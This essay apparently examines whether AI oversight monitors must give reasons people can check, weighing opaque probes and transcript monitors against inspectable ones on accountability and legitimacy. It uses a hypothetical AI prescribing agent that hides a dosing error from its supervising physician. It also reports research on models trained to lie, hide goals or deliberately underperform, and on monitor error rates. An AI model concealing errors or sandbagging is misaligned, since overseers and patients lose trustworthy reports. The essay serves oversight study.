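# Must AI oversight give human-readable reasons? Accountability, appeal and opaque monitors

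## Alarms, reasons and inspectable models

AI oversight means watching artificial intelligence systems in use and stepping in when they go wrong. People do some of this by reading logs and running tests, but an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) can take more actions in a day than any staff could read. Developers and public bodies therefore leave much of the watching to a *monitor*, a model or tool that scores or flags what an AI system or its users do. Some monitors raise only an *alarm*, a signal that something is wrong, without an explanation. Someone then makes an *oversight decision* based on the alarm, such as suspending the system, restricting it or clearing it for use.

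Such a decision can deprive a company of its product or leave patients with an unsafe one. The people affected usually ask for *reasons*, meaning the facts and the rule that support the decision, in a form that a competent person can check. Many accurate monitors don't provide them. The dispute is over whether legitimate oversight requires monitors that people can inspect, even where an opaque one predicts equally well.

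### A suspended prescribing agent

In a Utah programme, an AI chatbot called Doctronic handles prescription refills under a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the programme's immediate suspension. The Department of Commerce refused, and KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes its letter. The department gave one reason that others can check, which was that a licensed physician still reviewed every refill decision. It also gave an assurance that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch, but did not include their conclusions.

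In a harder but plausible hypothetical case, a hospital lets an AI agent renew prescriptions and adjust doses. The health regulator uses a monitor to score each of the agent's daily logs from 0 to 1 for concealing errors. One morning the score is 0.97, which ranks the log as highly suspicious but does not by itself mean there is a 97 per cent chance that the agent hid something. The regulator suspends the agent. The developer believes the agent hid nothing and appeals.

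Two monitors could have produced that score. On past logs, both flagged the same share of honest agents and missed the same share of dishonest ones. The score-only monitor outputs only 0.97. The citing monitor outputs 0.97 with three log entries and a rule. The entries show that the agent ordered double the intended dose of a blood thinner at 02:14, corrected the order at 02:31, and at 02:32 removed the first order from the summary that goes to the supervising physician. The rule, a condition of the agent's licence, requires it to report every dosing error to that physician, even if the error has been corrected.

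When the monitor cites entries, the developer's engineers can check whether those entries are genuine, and whether the agent removed the order or the hospital's own software did so in a nightly clean-up. They can also dispute the regulator's reading of the licence. If the monitor gives just a score, they can argue only that it sometimes errs, which the regulator already concedes.

An *inspectable model* is one whose route from input to output a competent person can follow and check, such as a short checklist with points for each item. An *opaque model* is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose route between them they cannot follow. Large neural networks are the usual example. The citing monitor is not necessarily inspectable, and may well be an opaque network with a second program attached that searches the log for entries that would fit the score. Its citations would then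 be an *after-the-fact explanation*, meaning one that comes from a separate process. They would be a *faithful explanation* only if those entries raised the score.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes how LIME, a well-known tool of this sort, explains a refused loan. LIME builds a simple linear model that would also have refused the applicant, and gives that model's coefficients as the explanation. Another applicant would get different coefficients, because a linear model can approximate a nonlinear one near a single case but not everywhere. Even so, the developer in the hospital case can compare the three cited entries with the log, whether or not those entries moved the score. A regulator can have either checkable reasons or a readable mechanism without having the other.

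### Explaining a score and justifying a suspension

When the developer demands "an explanation", it could be asking how the monitor works, including what the monitor reads and which patterns tend to raise scores. It could be asking why the monitor flagged this particular log this morning, or it might want the regulator to show that the suspension was right. A full answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. The developer could have a complete copy of the monitor's code and still not know which entries produced the 0.97. Even if it knew that, it might not know what rule forbids those entries, or why the regulator chose suspension over a warning.

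Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, borrows three terms from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules relating a program's inputs to its outputs, and structural transparency is knowledge of how the code generates results. Both concern the monitor in general, whereas run transparency is knowledge of how one particular input led to one particular output. The developer needs run transparency to understand the 0.97, but even complete transparency of all three kinds would not justify the suspension.

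Vredenburgh also sorts explanations of an action by what they appeal to. An intentional explanation gives the person's own reasons for acting. A causal explanation gives what brought the action about, which need not be a reason, as when Aruna fails to collect her friend from the airport because she is ill. A normative explanation gives the reasons in favour of an action. The suspension could have all three. The official in charge signed the order because she feared another scandal (intentional). The order reached her desk because the score had crossed a threshold of 0.95 (causal). The agent kept a dosing error from a physician, which its licence forbids (normative). An account of how the monitor works, or of why it flagged this log, is causal. A justification is normative, and it can be sound even if the official's only motive was fear.

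People easily confuse explaining a decision, justifying it and being able to challenge it. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, attribute this partly to a habit of reading intentions into decision systems, which leads those affected to ask why an outcome is right as well as how it came about. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly criticises scholars for treating an explanation of a decision as if it were the ability to challenge whether the decision was correct.

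*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision must preserve, compares its requirements with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of the parts of an argument. In the hospital case with the citing monitor, the claim is that the agent must stop prescribing, and the data are the three log entries. The warrant, which justifies the step from data to claim, is the licence condition. Its backing is the statute that lets the regulator set and enforce such conditions. A qualifier might limit the suspension to the length of an inquiry. Proof that the hospital's software removed the order would be a rebuttal.

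The bare score fits the same layout. The only datum is the score of 0.97, the warrant is a policy of suspending any agent that scores above 0.95, and the backing is the monitor's past accuracy. This is a justification of a sort, and a competent person can check some of it. But only the score concerns what the agent did that night, so the developer can do little to rebut the justification except challenge the monitor or the policy in general.

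In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use "justification" more widely, to cover the case for using a model at all, on the whole population. They take the evidence for a model's reliability to be its overall track record. A regulator could have an excellent case for running its monitor in every hospital in the country but a poor one for suspending a particular agent.

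### Readable but unjustified, opaque but justified

Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent algorithm that allocates donated organs on legitimate and socially accepted factors, except that driving a red sports car cuts a patient's likelihood of fair allocation by a tenth. Anyone can read that rule, and those who do will trust the algorithm less. A monitor could have the same flaw if it were a ten-line checklist that added 0.4 to the score of any agent that works nights. The developer could work out the full 0.97 score by hand and would find that 0.4 of it has no bearing on concealment. Being able to inspect the monitor helps the developer find the flaw, but it doesn't justify the suspension.

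Their example of the opposite case is a court of appeal. Unless somebody produces evidence of something like a bribe, an American appeals court usually asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, not what really moved the judge, who may be a former prosecutor inclined to favour the police. The decision can be justified even if the judge's actual motives remain unknown. Likewise, an inspector who receives only the 0.97 might open the log herself, find the three entries, look up the licence condition and suspend the agent on those grounds. The log and the licence condition would justify the suspension, even though the alarm prompted her to look.

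Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. The court analogy supports less than that. It is an argument against requiring inspectable monitors, but not against requiring somebody to state reasons. An appeals court can ignore the judge's mind because the judge wrote an opinion, whereas the score-only monitor produces no such document. If no inspector opens the log, the appeal body can review only the score and the monitor's track record.

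### Accountability, contestability, recourse and legitimacy

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines *accountability* as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a formal fine to a ruined public image. On Bovens's view, an actor that cannot face consequences is only providing information. Transparency is not enough either, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum is scrutinising the conduct. In the hospital case, the developer is accountable to the regulator for the agent, and the regulator is accountable to the appeal body for the suspension. The monitor is not the actor in either relation. Nobody can fine or dismiss it, so whoever acts on its score has to explain and justify that decision.

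An *affected party* is a person or organisation that an oversight decision burdens or fails to protect. Examples are the developer and, if the regulator clears an agent that does hide errors, a patient. *Contestability* means that an affected party has the information and the procedure needed to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision. *Record Sufficiency* argues that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one recorded, but that a good record does not itself create a right to contest or a procedure for doing so.

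*Recourse* is guidance on what to change to get a different decision next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) say in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that research on explainable AI has largely concentrated on recourse. Huang and Grote point out that a person who seeks recourse assumes the decision was sound, while a person who contests it assumes something went wrong. For example, advice that the score will fall if the agent files its corrections sooner is recourse, which doesn't help a developer who maintains that the agent filed everything.

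*Legitimacy* is a body's right to exercise power over others, and the public can accept a body that lacks it. Kolářová and Schmude suggest that justifications can make unfavourable decisions easier to accept for people who share the institution's aims, but they could also help a body with no right to decide gain acceptance. The Utah doctors' complaint was partly about legitimacy, since they held that overseeing refills is a job for licensed practitioners and that the state had gone ahead without consulting them. They would have had that grievance even if every refill had been safe. Vredenburgh ties legitimacy to explanation, arguing that institutions people cannot avoid are legitimate only if those people can learn the rules and correct mistakes.

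### What control requires

If controlling a system requires a model of it, then perhaps good control brings understanding with it, and reasons with no extra work. The usual authority for this premise is a theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They use "regulator" in the engineer's sense, for anything that responds to a system so as to keep outcomes under control, as a thermostat does.

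Let S be the states of the system, R the regulator's responses and Z the outcomes, where each pair of state and response fixes one outcome. By their definition, regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as possible, which roughly means that outcomes vary as little as they can. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore reach a single outcome from each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. Its responses are then a function of the system's states, h: S → R.

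In the theorem, "model" means only that function, in which the best regulator without needless complications does one definite thing for each state of the system. For the hospital, a two-row table would be enough, with one row for suspending the agent if it conceals errors and another for leaving it running if it doesn't. The proof doesn't require that anyone be able to read the table or follow how the regulator finds the right row. Conant and Ashby's examples include a hunter shooting at a pheasant and a cow keeping its blood warm. They allow that the model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", which is a fair description of how training produces a neural network. Low entropy also doesn't make an outcome good, since a regulator that held every patient at the same wrong dose would fully meet the theorem's definition of the best regulator.

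Later work has strengthened the theorem without showing that a regulator's model must be readable. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) objects that the original proof shows only that a good regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state, not that it does so internally. It then proves that an optimal regulator must contain a model if information arrives in stages, storing it uses resources, and later information can pose many different decision problems. Such a regulator must store exactly the probabilities that the early information supports, but it can encode them in any way. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. However, that interpretation may be trivial, and proving that one exists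 does not give an inspector one they can use.

Under these theorems, an opaque monitor could be part of a perfect system of control. If oversight needs reasons that people can read, the need must come from somewhere else. It might come from legitimacy, if a regulator is not entitled to stop a company's product and change patients' care because of a score it cannot explain. It might come from standards of evidence. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the hospital wants the agent back and cites three months of low scores, an opaque monitor's output might not be enough to support that argument. Or the need might come from the appeal itself, if the developer must know the reasons for a decision to show that the regulator was wrong.

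## What equal predictive accuracy settles and what it leaves open

In the hospital case, the score-only monitor and the citing monitor made mistakes at the same rate on past logs. A regulator that wants only to catch dishonest agents and leave honest ones alone might therefore buy the cheaper one. Several philosophers defend a similar position in medicine, where an opaque program can sometimes diagnose a disease better than a doctor. If their argument also applies to oversight, requiring reasons costs money and may reduce accuracy, without preventing any mistakes.

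### The case for relying on a track record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend *computational reliabilism*. Reliabilism is the view that a person is justified in believing something if the belief comes from a process that usually gets things right. In their example, medical staff can justifiably believe that a chemotherapy dose is right if the program that calculated it is reliable, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

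One premise is that transparency cannot supply this justification. An after-the-fact explanation, such as a heat map or a decision tree, may look convincing, but it comes from a second opaque program. Until someone vouches for that program, a doctor has no grounds for thinking that the explanation shows how the first program works. The other premise is that people can establish reliability without seeing inside the program. They can compare results with known solutions and experimental data, test whether a result is an artefact of the model, review where the program has succeeded and failed, and ask experts.

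These checks require more than a good test score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test and still not be a reliable process, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

The premise about transparency is an objection to after-the-fact explanations but not to inspectable models. Someone who adds up a ten-line checklist needs no second program to interpret it. Durán and Jongsma ask whether inspectable algorithms would defeat the purpose of using AI, which is a worry about performance rather than trust. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also point out that Durán and Jongsma seem to contradict themselves, writing in one place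 that their theory does not require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary for establishing reliability.

The results of outside checks can go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. After the factory closes, the program keeps making the same inference, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone. An AI monitor is at least as vulnerable to this problem, since developers keep replacing the models it checks.

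A track record also requires knowing which past verdicts were right. A pathologist can usually establish whether a tumour was malignant. For monitors that detect lying, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a circularity, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies they can verify in some other way, and these may differ from the lies a regulator most fears.

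The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019, which *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) summarizes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure how lithium works. London argues that whether a treatment works matters more to patients than whether their doctor can explain it. Less accurate models lead to missed diagnoses, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

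Véliz and colleagues reply that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate program doesn't guarantee healthier patients, because doctors may misread its output or refuse to use it. Buijsman extends the point to high-risk decisions in general, citing experiments in which people relied on accurate systems too little or too much. Hatherley's and Buijsman's objections show that accuracy isn't enough for good outcomes, but they don't show that explanations would improve those outcomes.

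London's argument also applies only where knowledge of causes is poor, as it is for why lithium steadies mood. Whether an agent removed a dosing error from a summary is a different sort of question, because people wrote the licence condition and the log records what happened. The regulator uses a monitor in that case because nobody has time to read every log. Lithium is a closer comparison for monitors that look for deception inside a neural network, since researchers have no settled theory of how networks represent a lie.

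Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the reasons for requiring explanations one by one. According to Buijsman's account, she holds that a reliable system already gives decision-makers the justification they need. To prevent discrimination, auditors can compare outcomes across groups and correct a biased model without inspecting its internal workings. A regulator could likewise compare false-alarm rates for agents that work days and agents that work nights. That would expose a pattern, but a developer could not use it to determine whether the alarm about its own agent was false. Huang and Grote see this gap between a model's track record and a single decision.

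Durán and Jongsma do not say that reliability justifies action. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. A regulator could likewise accept that a score of 0.97 is a reliable sign of trouble and still have to decide between a warning and a suspension.

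### Whether an inspectable monitor would do as well

The strength of the argument from accuracy depends on what else the regulator could use. An inspectable monitor might be as accurate as the opaque one or less accurate, or nobody might know how to build one.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use an inspectable model when it performs as well as an opaque one. An after-the-fact explanation that agreed with the opaque model on every input could replace the model, but a simpler one that sometimes disagrees is wrong about the model in those cases, and users may not know which they are. She also argues that when data come in meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions, many different models tend to predict about equally well. The larger that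 group is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Developers can't know that accuracy requires an opaque model until they have seriously tried to build an inspectable one.

London's argument doesn't apply here, because nobody loses any accuracy. Even a regulator that cares only about outcomes has a reason to choose the inspectable monitor. In a checklist, the toxic factory would appear as a line with points beside it, and anyone who knew that the factory had closed could cross it out. The remaining objection is that a good simple model can take a lot of expert work to build.

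Scholars disagree about how often accuracy and inspectability conflict. Hatherley and colleagues note that restricting a model's size or using simpler rules often lowers its accuracy. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, agree that some of the most accurate algorithms cannot be made inspectable, and want lawmakers to acknowledge this trade-off openly instead of settling for after-the-fact explanations. Buijsman, however, cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and inspectability. These findings are compatible, because there may be no general relation across tasks even if simplifying a model lowers its accuracy on a particular one.

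Suppose that for every thousand dishonest agents, the opaque monitor misses 10 and the best inspectable one misses 50. If the regulator insists on the inspectable monitor, another 40 agents per thousand go on hiding errors from physicians. London's objection then has real weight, and the regulator would need to say what benefit justifies missing those 40. It might answer that it will wrongly suspend fewer honest agents, because developers can point out the monitor's mistakes. Whether that is true depends on the numbers in the particular case.

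### Probes and monitors that read transcripts

For AI agents, the relevant comparison is between two kinds of opaque monitor. The first is an *activation probe*, a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Probes need little extra compute because the monitored model has already produced those numbers. The second is another language model that reads a transcript of what the agent did and scores it. That model can also explain its score in ordinary language, though the explanation may not be faithful to how it reached the score.

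A probe normally produces only a score. Even when a probe is just a weighted sum, its weights apply to thousands of numbers that have no agreed meaning, so an inspector could check the addition without learning what the probe had detected.

In early comparisons, large language models slightly outperformed probes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. When they allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 per cent. The probes used about a millionth of the computing. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed three language models, but only small ones such as GPT-4o mini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026),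 in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in its products.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for probes. The researchers gave AI agents an ordinary job along with a hidden task that the user had not requested, and measured how well monitors could pick out the steps that served the hidden task. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The best probes reached 98.7 per cent on one set of tests and 98.0 per cent on another, against 97.7 and 97.6 per cent for the best monitors that read transcripts. But monitors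 with nearly equal AUROC can still differ widely at the setting a regulator would use. When the researchers set each monitor to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of good steps, the best probe on one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a language model did.

The language models in that comparison saw the agent's actions but not its written reasoning, and access to the reasoning can make a large difference. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. When they instructed models to lie, the median for detectors that used activations or word probabilities was between 0.81 and 0.85. On 13 models that they had trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but this overstates its ability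 because the researchers had chosen models whose true beliefs showed up in their reasoning. Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested new probes on seven models from the same project and one of their own. AUROC was above 90 per cent on five of the eight but only 63 per cent on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Equal predictive accuracy therefore has to be established separately for each task and each generation of models.

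In one of their experiments, only an opaque monitor was available. Two models denied having the same hidden goal in the same way. One was telling the truth, and the researchers had trained the other to have the goal and conceal it. With the reasoning removed, a reader couldn't tell from the transcripts which model was lying, but a probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5 per cent. If a regulator accepted only monitors that could cite evidence from the transcript, it couldn't catch this lie from the denial itself and would have to wait for the model to act on its goal.

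However, the model could still have a hidden goal even if the probe flagged nothing. The dishonest model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. When it talked to users of the free version, the probe flagged just 2 per cent of its denials. The researchers suggest that in those conversations the model may not, in a sense, have believed that it had the goal.

Their probes also show that the accuracy lost by using a simpler design can vary between models. On most of the larger models, simple and complex designs scored within five percentage points of each other. On Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the complex designs scored 98 per cent and a simpler one, a set of weighted sums, scored 89.

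### How many alarms are right

A regulator cannot tell from an AUROC how often an alarm will be right. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in its input. The probe had an AUROC of 92.2 per cent, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

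Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms if misconduct is rare. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 sessions (0.1 per cent) involve misconduct, a monitor with 99 per cent sensitivity flags 990 of them. With 99 per cent specificity, it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 good sessions, which is 9,990. Only 990 of its 10,980 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are correct.

Now suppose that the monitor gives reasons they can check to the people who review every alarm, and that these reviewers dismiss 90 per cent of the false alarms and mistakenly dismiss 5 per cent of the true ones. These rates are invented for illustration. About 940 true alarms and 999 false ones would remain, so about 48 per cent of the remaining alarms would be true.

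| | True alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Reviewers whom reasons help | about 940 | 999 | 48% |
| Reviewers who dismiss 90% at random | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The last row assumes that the reasons don't help reviewers tell true alarms from false ones. If reviewers still dismiss nine in ten alarms, the share of alarms that are right stays at 9 per cent, and 891 more bad sessions get through. Review improves that share only if reviewers keep true alarms at a higher rate than false ones. At the assumed rates of 95 per cent for true alarms and 10 per cent for false ones, review multiplies the odds that an alarm is right by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.

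That calculation does not require reasons. A second opaque monitor that passed on 95 per cent of true alarms and 10 per cent of false ones would produce the same 48 per cent. Kramár and colleagues did something similar when they used a language model to judge the 8 per cent of cases on which their probe was least certain. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The arithmetic strongly supports a second check by a person or system that makes different mistakes. It favours reasons only if they let reviewers sort alarms better than they could with just the log, or with fewer resources than a second monitor would need.

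Repeated checks make the problem worse. Gao calculates that a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per check becomes 40 per cent over ten independent checks. If the monitor above made ten independent checks per session, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it would flag about 95,500 good sessions instead of 9,990, and only about one flagged session in a hundred would be bad.

### Equally accurate monitors that flag different agents

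Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about the same individual, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose a regulator has two monitors with the error rates above. Each wrongly flags 9,990 good sessions and misses 10 bad ones, but they need not make these errors on the same sessions. In the extreme case, the second monitor would clear 10,000 of the 10,980 sessions the first one flags, and both would still be right about 99 per cent of all sessions.

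Real monitors fall between complete agreement and this extreme. McKenzie and colleagues infer that probes and language models make different types of errors, because combining them improved results even when the language model was weaker. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with the same design varied considerably depending on the random numbers used to start their training, so they recommend training many and keeping the best. The regulator could therefore suspend a different developer's agent if it started training its probe with a different random number.

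The regulator is suspending the developer's agent on the grounds that this particular agent hid something. If an equally good monitor clears the agent, those grounds are much weaker. Some people would dismiss the disagreement between monitors, because any monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will burden 9,990 honest users of the system, and swapping monitors only changes which users. That is a fair answer to a complaint about the total amount of harm, but a poor answer to the developer.

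Developers could ask the regulator to run the disputed log through several equally accurate monitors and disclose any differences in their results, without needing to know how the monitors work. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because monitors trained on the same examples can make the same mistake. Inspectable monitors also give different results, but people can then find the line where two checklists differ and argue about which is right.

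### Convicting on statistics alone

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case that suggests a high probability is sometimes not enough. Of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, 499 paid and 501 climbed the fence. There were no tickets and no witnesses, and the organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1 per cent, and civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely than not. Yet most people think he should not have to pay. By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who did nothing wrong. Most people would accept the word of a witness who saw him on the fence, even though witnesses make mistakes.

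In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguishes the two kinds of evidence by their causes. The man's climbing the fence would have caused the witness's report, but he has nothing to do with how many other people climbed it. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) argue instead that if he had paid, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the headcount would have been almost the same. They add that courts have a practical reason to care, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a spectator no reason to pay if the statistics will count against him either way. Martin Smith proposes that a mistaken witness calls for an explanation, such as bad light or a grudge, but that none is needed if a spectator picked from the crowd turns out to have paid.

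Others accept the uncomfortable result. They argue that if a headcount gives the right answer more often than a witness, a court that on principle listens only to the witness will make more mistakes, and innocent people will be harmed as a result.

The puzzle doesn't arise at first for the monitor with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity, because only 9 per cent of its alarms are right, which is too few to meet the civil standard. If 1 per cent of sessions were bad, exactly half its alarms would be right, so the puzzle arises when misconduct is more common than that. It also arises when the regulator uses the monitor only on agents it already suspects.

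Whether a score resembles the headcount or the witness depends on what raised it. If removing the first order from the summary pushed the score to 0.97, an honest log would have scored lower, and the alarm is something like testimony. If the score is high because agents at that hospital often conceal errors, this agent would have received it however it behaved. The postcode in Véliz and colleagues' cancer example works the second way. Either type of monitor could have an excellent track record. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a detector that scored above chance on a compliance test by picking up a shared signal rather than the signal specialised for compliance.

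The regulator can test this without opening the monitor by putting the missing order back into the summary and scoring the log again. If the score stays at 0.97, the removal had little to do with it. If the score drops to 0.2, the monitor was responding to the removal, and the alarm is much better evidence that someone or something took the order out, though not that the agent did. If the hospital's nightly clean-up had deleted the order, the log might look the same and get the same score, and the regulator could find out what deleted it only from the software's own records.

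## Legitimacy and accountability: the arguments for owing people reasons

Suppose the test and the hospital's software records both show that the agent deleted the order. The regulator keeps this to itself and tells the developer only that the suspension stands. It has good evidence and has reached the right answer. Several philosophers would say that the regulator has still wronged someone. Some think it owes reasons to the public, which gave it its power, and others think it owes them to the developer.

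### Power that the public can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they cannot do the same in return. His first premise is that computer systems give some people more of this power. For example, the American company Northpointe owns COMPAS, a secret program that informs decisions about whom to detain before trial. Northpointe's chief executive can influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once by telling engineers to change the program's definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could do this outside the proper legislative and judicial processes. A regulator that put the same monitor in every hospital would gain power in a similar way, as would the monitor's vendor.

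The second premise is that good results do not by themselves make power permissible. The right people must hold it, which Lazar calls proper authority, and they must use it in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy. Authority comes from authorisation, typically through democratic processes. Procedural legitimacy requires limits on what officials may do, rules that people know in advance, and the same treatment for like cases. People must be able to see and answer the evidence when a decision goes against them, and there must be a way to challenge and, if necessary, replace officials. Lazar allows exceptions when something morally overwhelming is at stake, so a regulator with only minutes to stop an agent from poisoning a ward could act first.

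People who think that competence is enough would reject this premise. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, answer that investing far more wisely than a friend doesn't entitle someone to run the friend's finances. By the same reasoning, a monitor's low error rate shows that a regulator uses its power well, but not why the regulator is entitled to that power.

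A more serious challenge is London's argument that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether anyone can explain it. Lazar replies that the same argument would support a wise dictator. He adds that opacity is easier to accept in medicine, where researchers can test treatments in randomised trials and patients have good reasons to trust doctors, partly because both want the patient to recover. A monitor that looks for concealment can't be tested this way, because it is hard to establish that an agent lied. The regulator's interests should match those of patients, but they often conflict with the developer's.

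Lazar's third premise, a publicity requirement, is that the people who authorise power must be able to find out whether officials are using it legitimately. His practical argument is that people can't hold officials to the rules unless they can tell when officials break them. He also makes the stronger claim that power exercised without this publicity is not legitimate, even if officials follow every rule. He imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random. The computer notifies them directly and keeps no record. One constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Lazar argues that she has no authority over the passer-by because she can't show that she is a constable, even though the computer chose her.

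This example doesn't fully support the stronger claim, because the constable cannot prove her appointment, whereas the health regulator can produce the statute that created it. A regulator that has a statute and secretly follows every rule seems unaccountable but still entitled to act. Lazar would answer that citizens are the equals of officials only if they can tell that officials treat them as equals. Even someone who rejects that answer can accept the practical argument, which is enough for the next step.

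On this argument, publicity requires officials to be able to explain their decisions, including which rule they applied, what data their tools were trained on, and whether similar cases were treated alike. They must also say whether the result was robust. The public should be able to find out if a small change in the log would have reversed it, or if engineers chose arbitrarily between equally good models that would have flagged different agents. A regulator would therefore have to disclose that a different random number in training might have led it to suspend someone else's agent.

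Babic and colleagues hold that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification but not to an explanation. Lazar objects that a justification can show that the suspension was correct without showing how officials reached it or whether they had the authority to. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision has no justification. But Babic and colleagues allow a justification to rest on the process as well as the outcome, which brings the two positions closer.

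Most of Lazar's requirements concern the system rather than individual cases. Officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, at a level that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, and they need only be able to provide them on request. One of his arguments goes further, comparing a community that governs itself with models that even scientists don't understand to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. The comparison is unfair to a tested monitor, because the horoscope reader has no evidence that horoscopes work, while the regulator has past logs as evidence that the monitor works. The regulator therefore understands why it relies on the monitor, even without understanding how the monitor reaches its decisions. Lazar also treats self-determination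 as a matter of degree, so this argument counts against opaque models without ruling them out.

### An interest in speaking for oneself

Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation* begins with the person affected by a decision. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its output to help decide whom to dismiss. The dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

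Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and sets three tests for one. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat. It must be necessary, meaning it protects that interest better than the alternatives would. And it must impose only a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

The interest she has in mind is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to tell decision-makers what one needs when they write the rules, to plan one's conduct around those rules, and to get mistakes corrected. She argues that this interest is weighty wherever people cannot avoid an institution in which others have authority over them. This includes private institutions that distribute goods people can't reasonably do without. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies both threaten this interest, and the right she defends applies to both.

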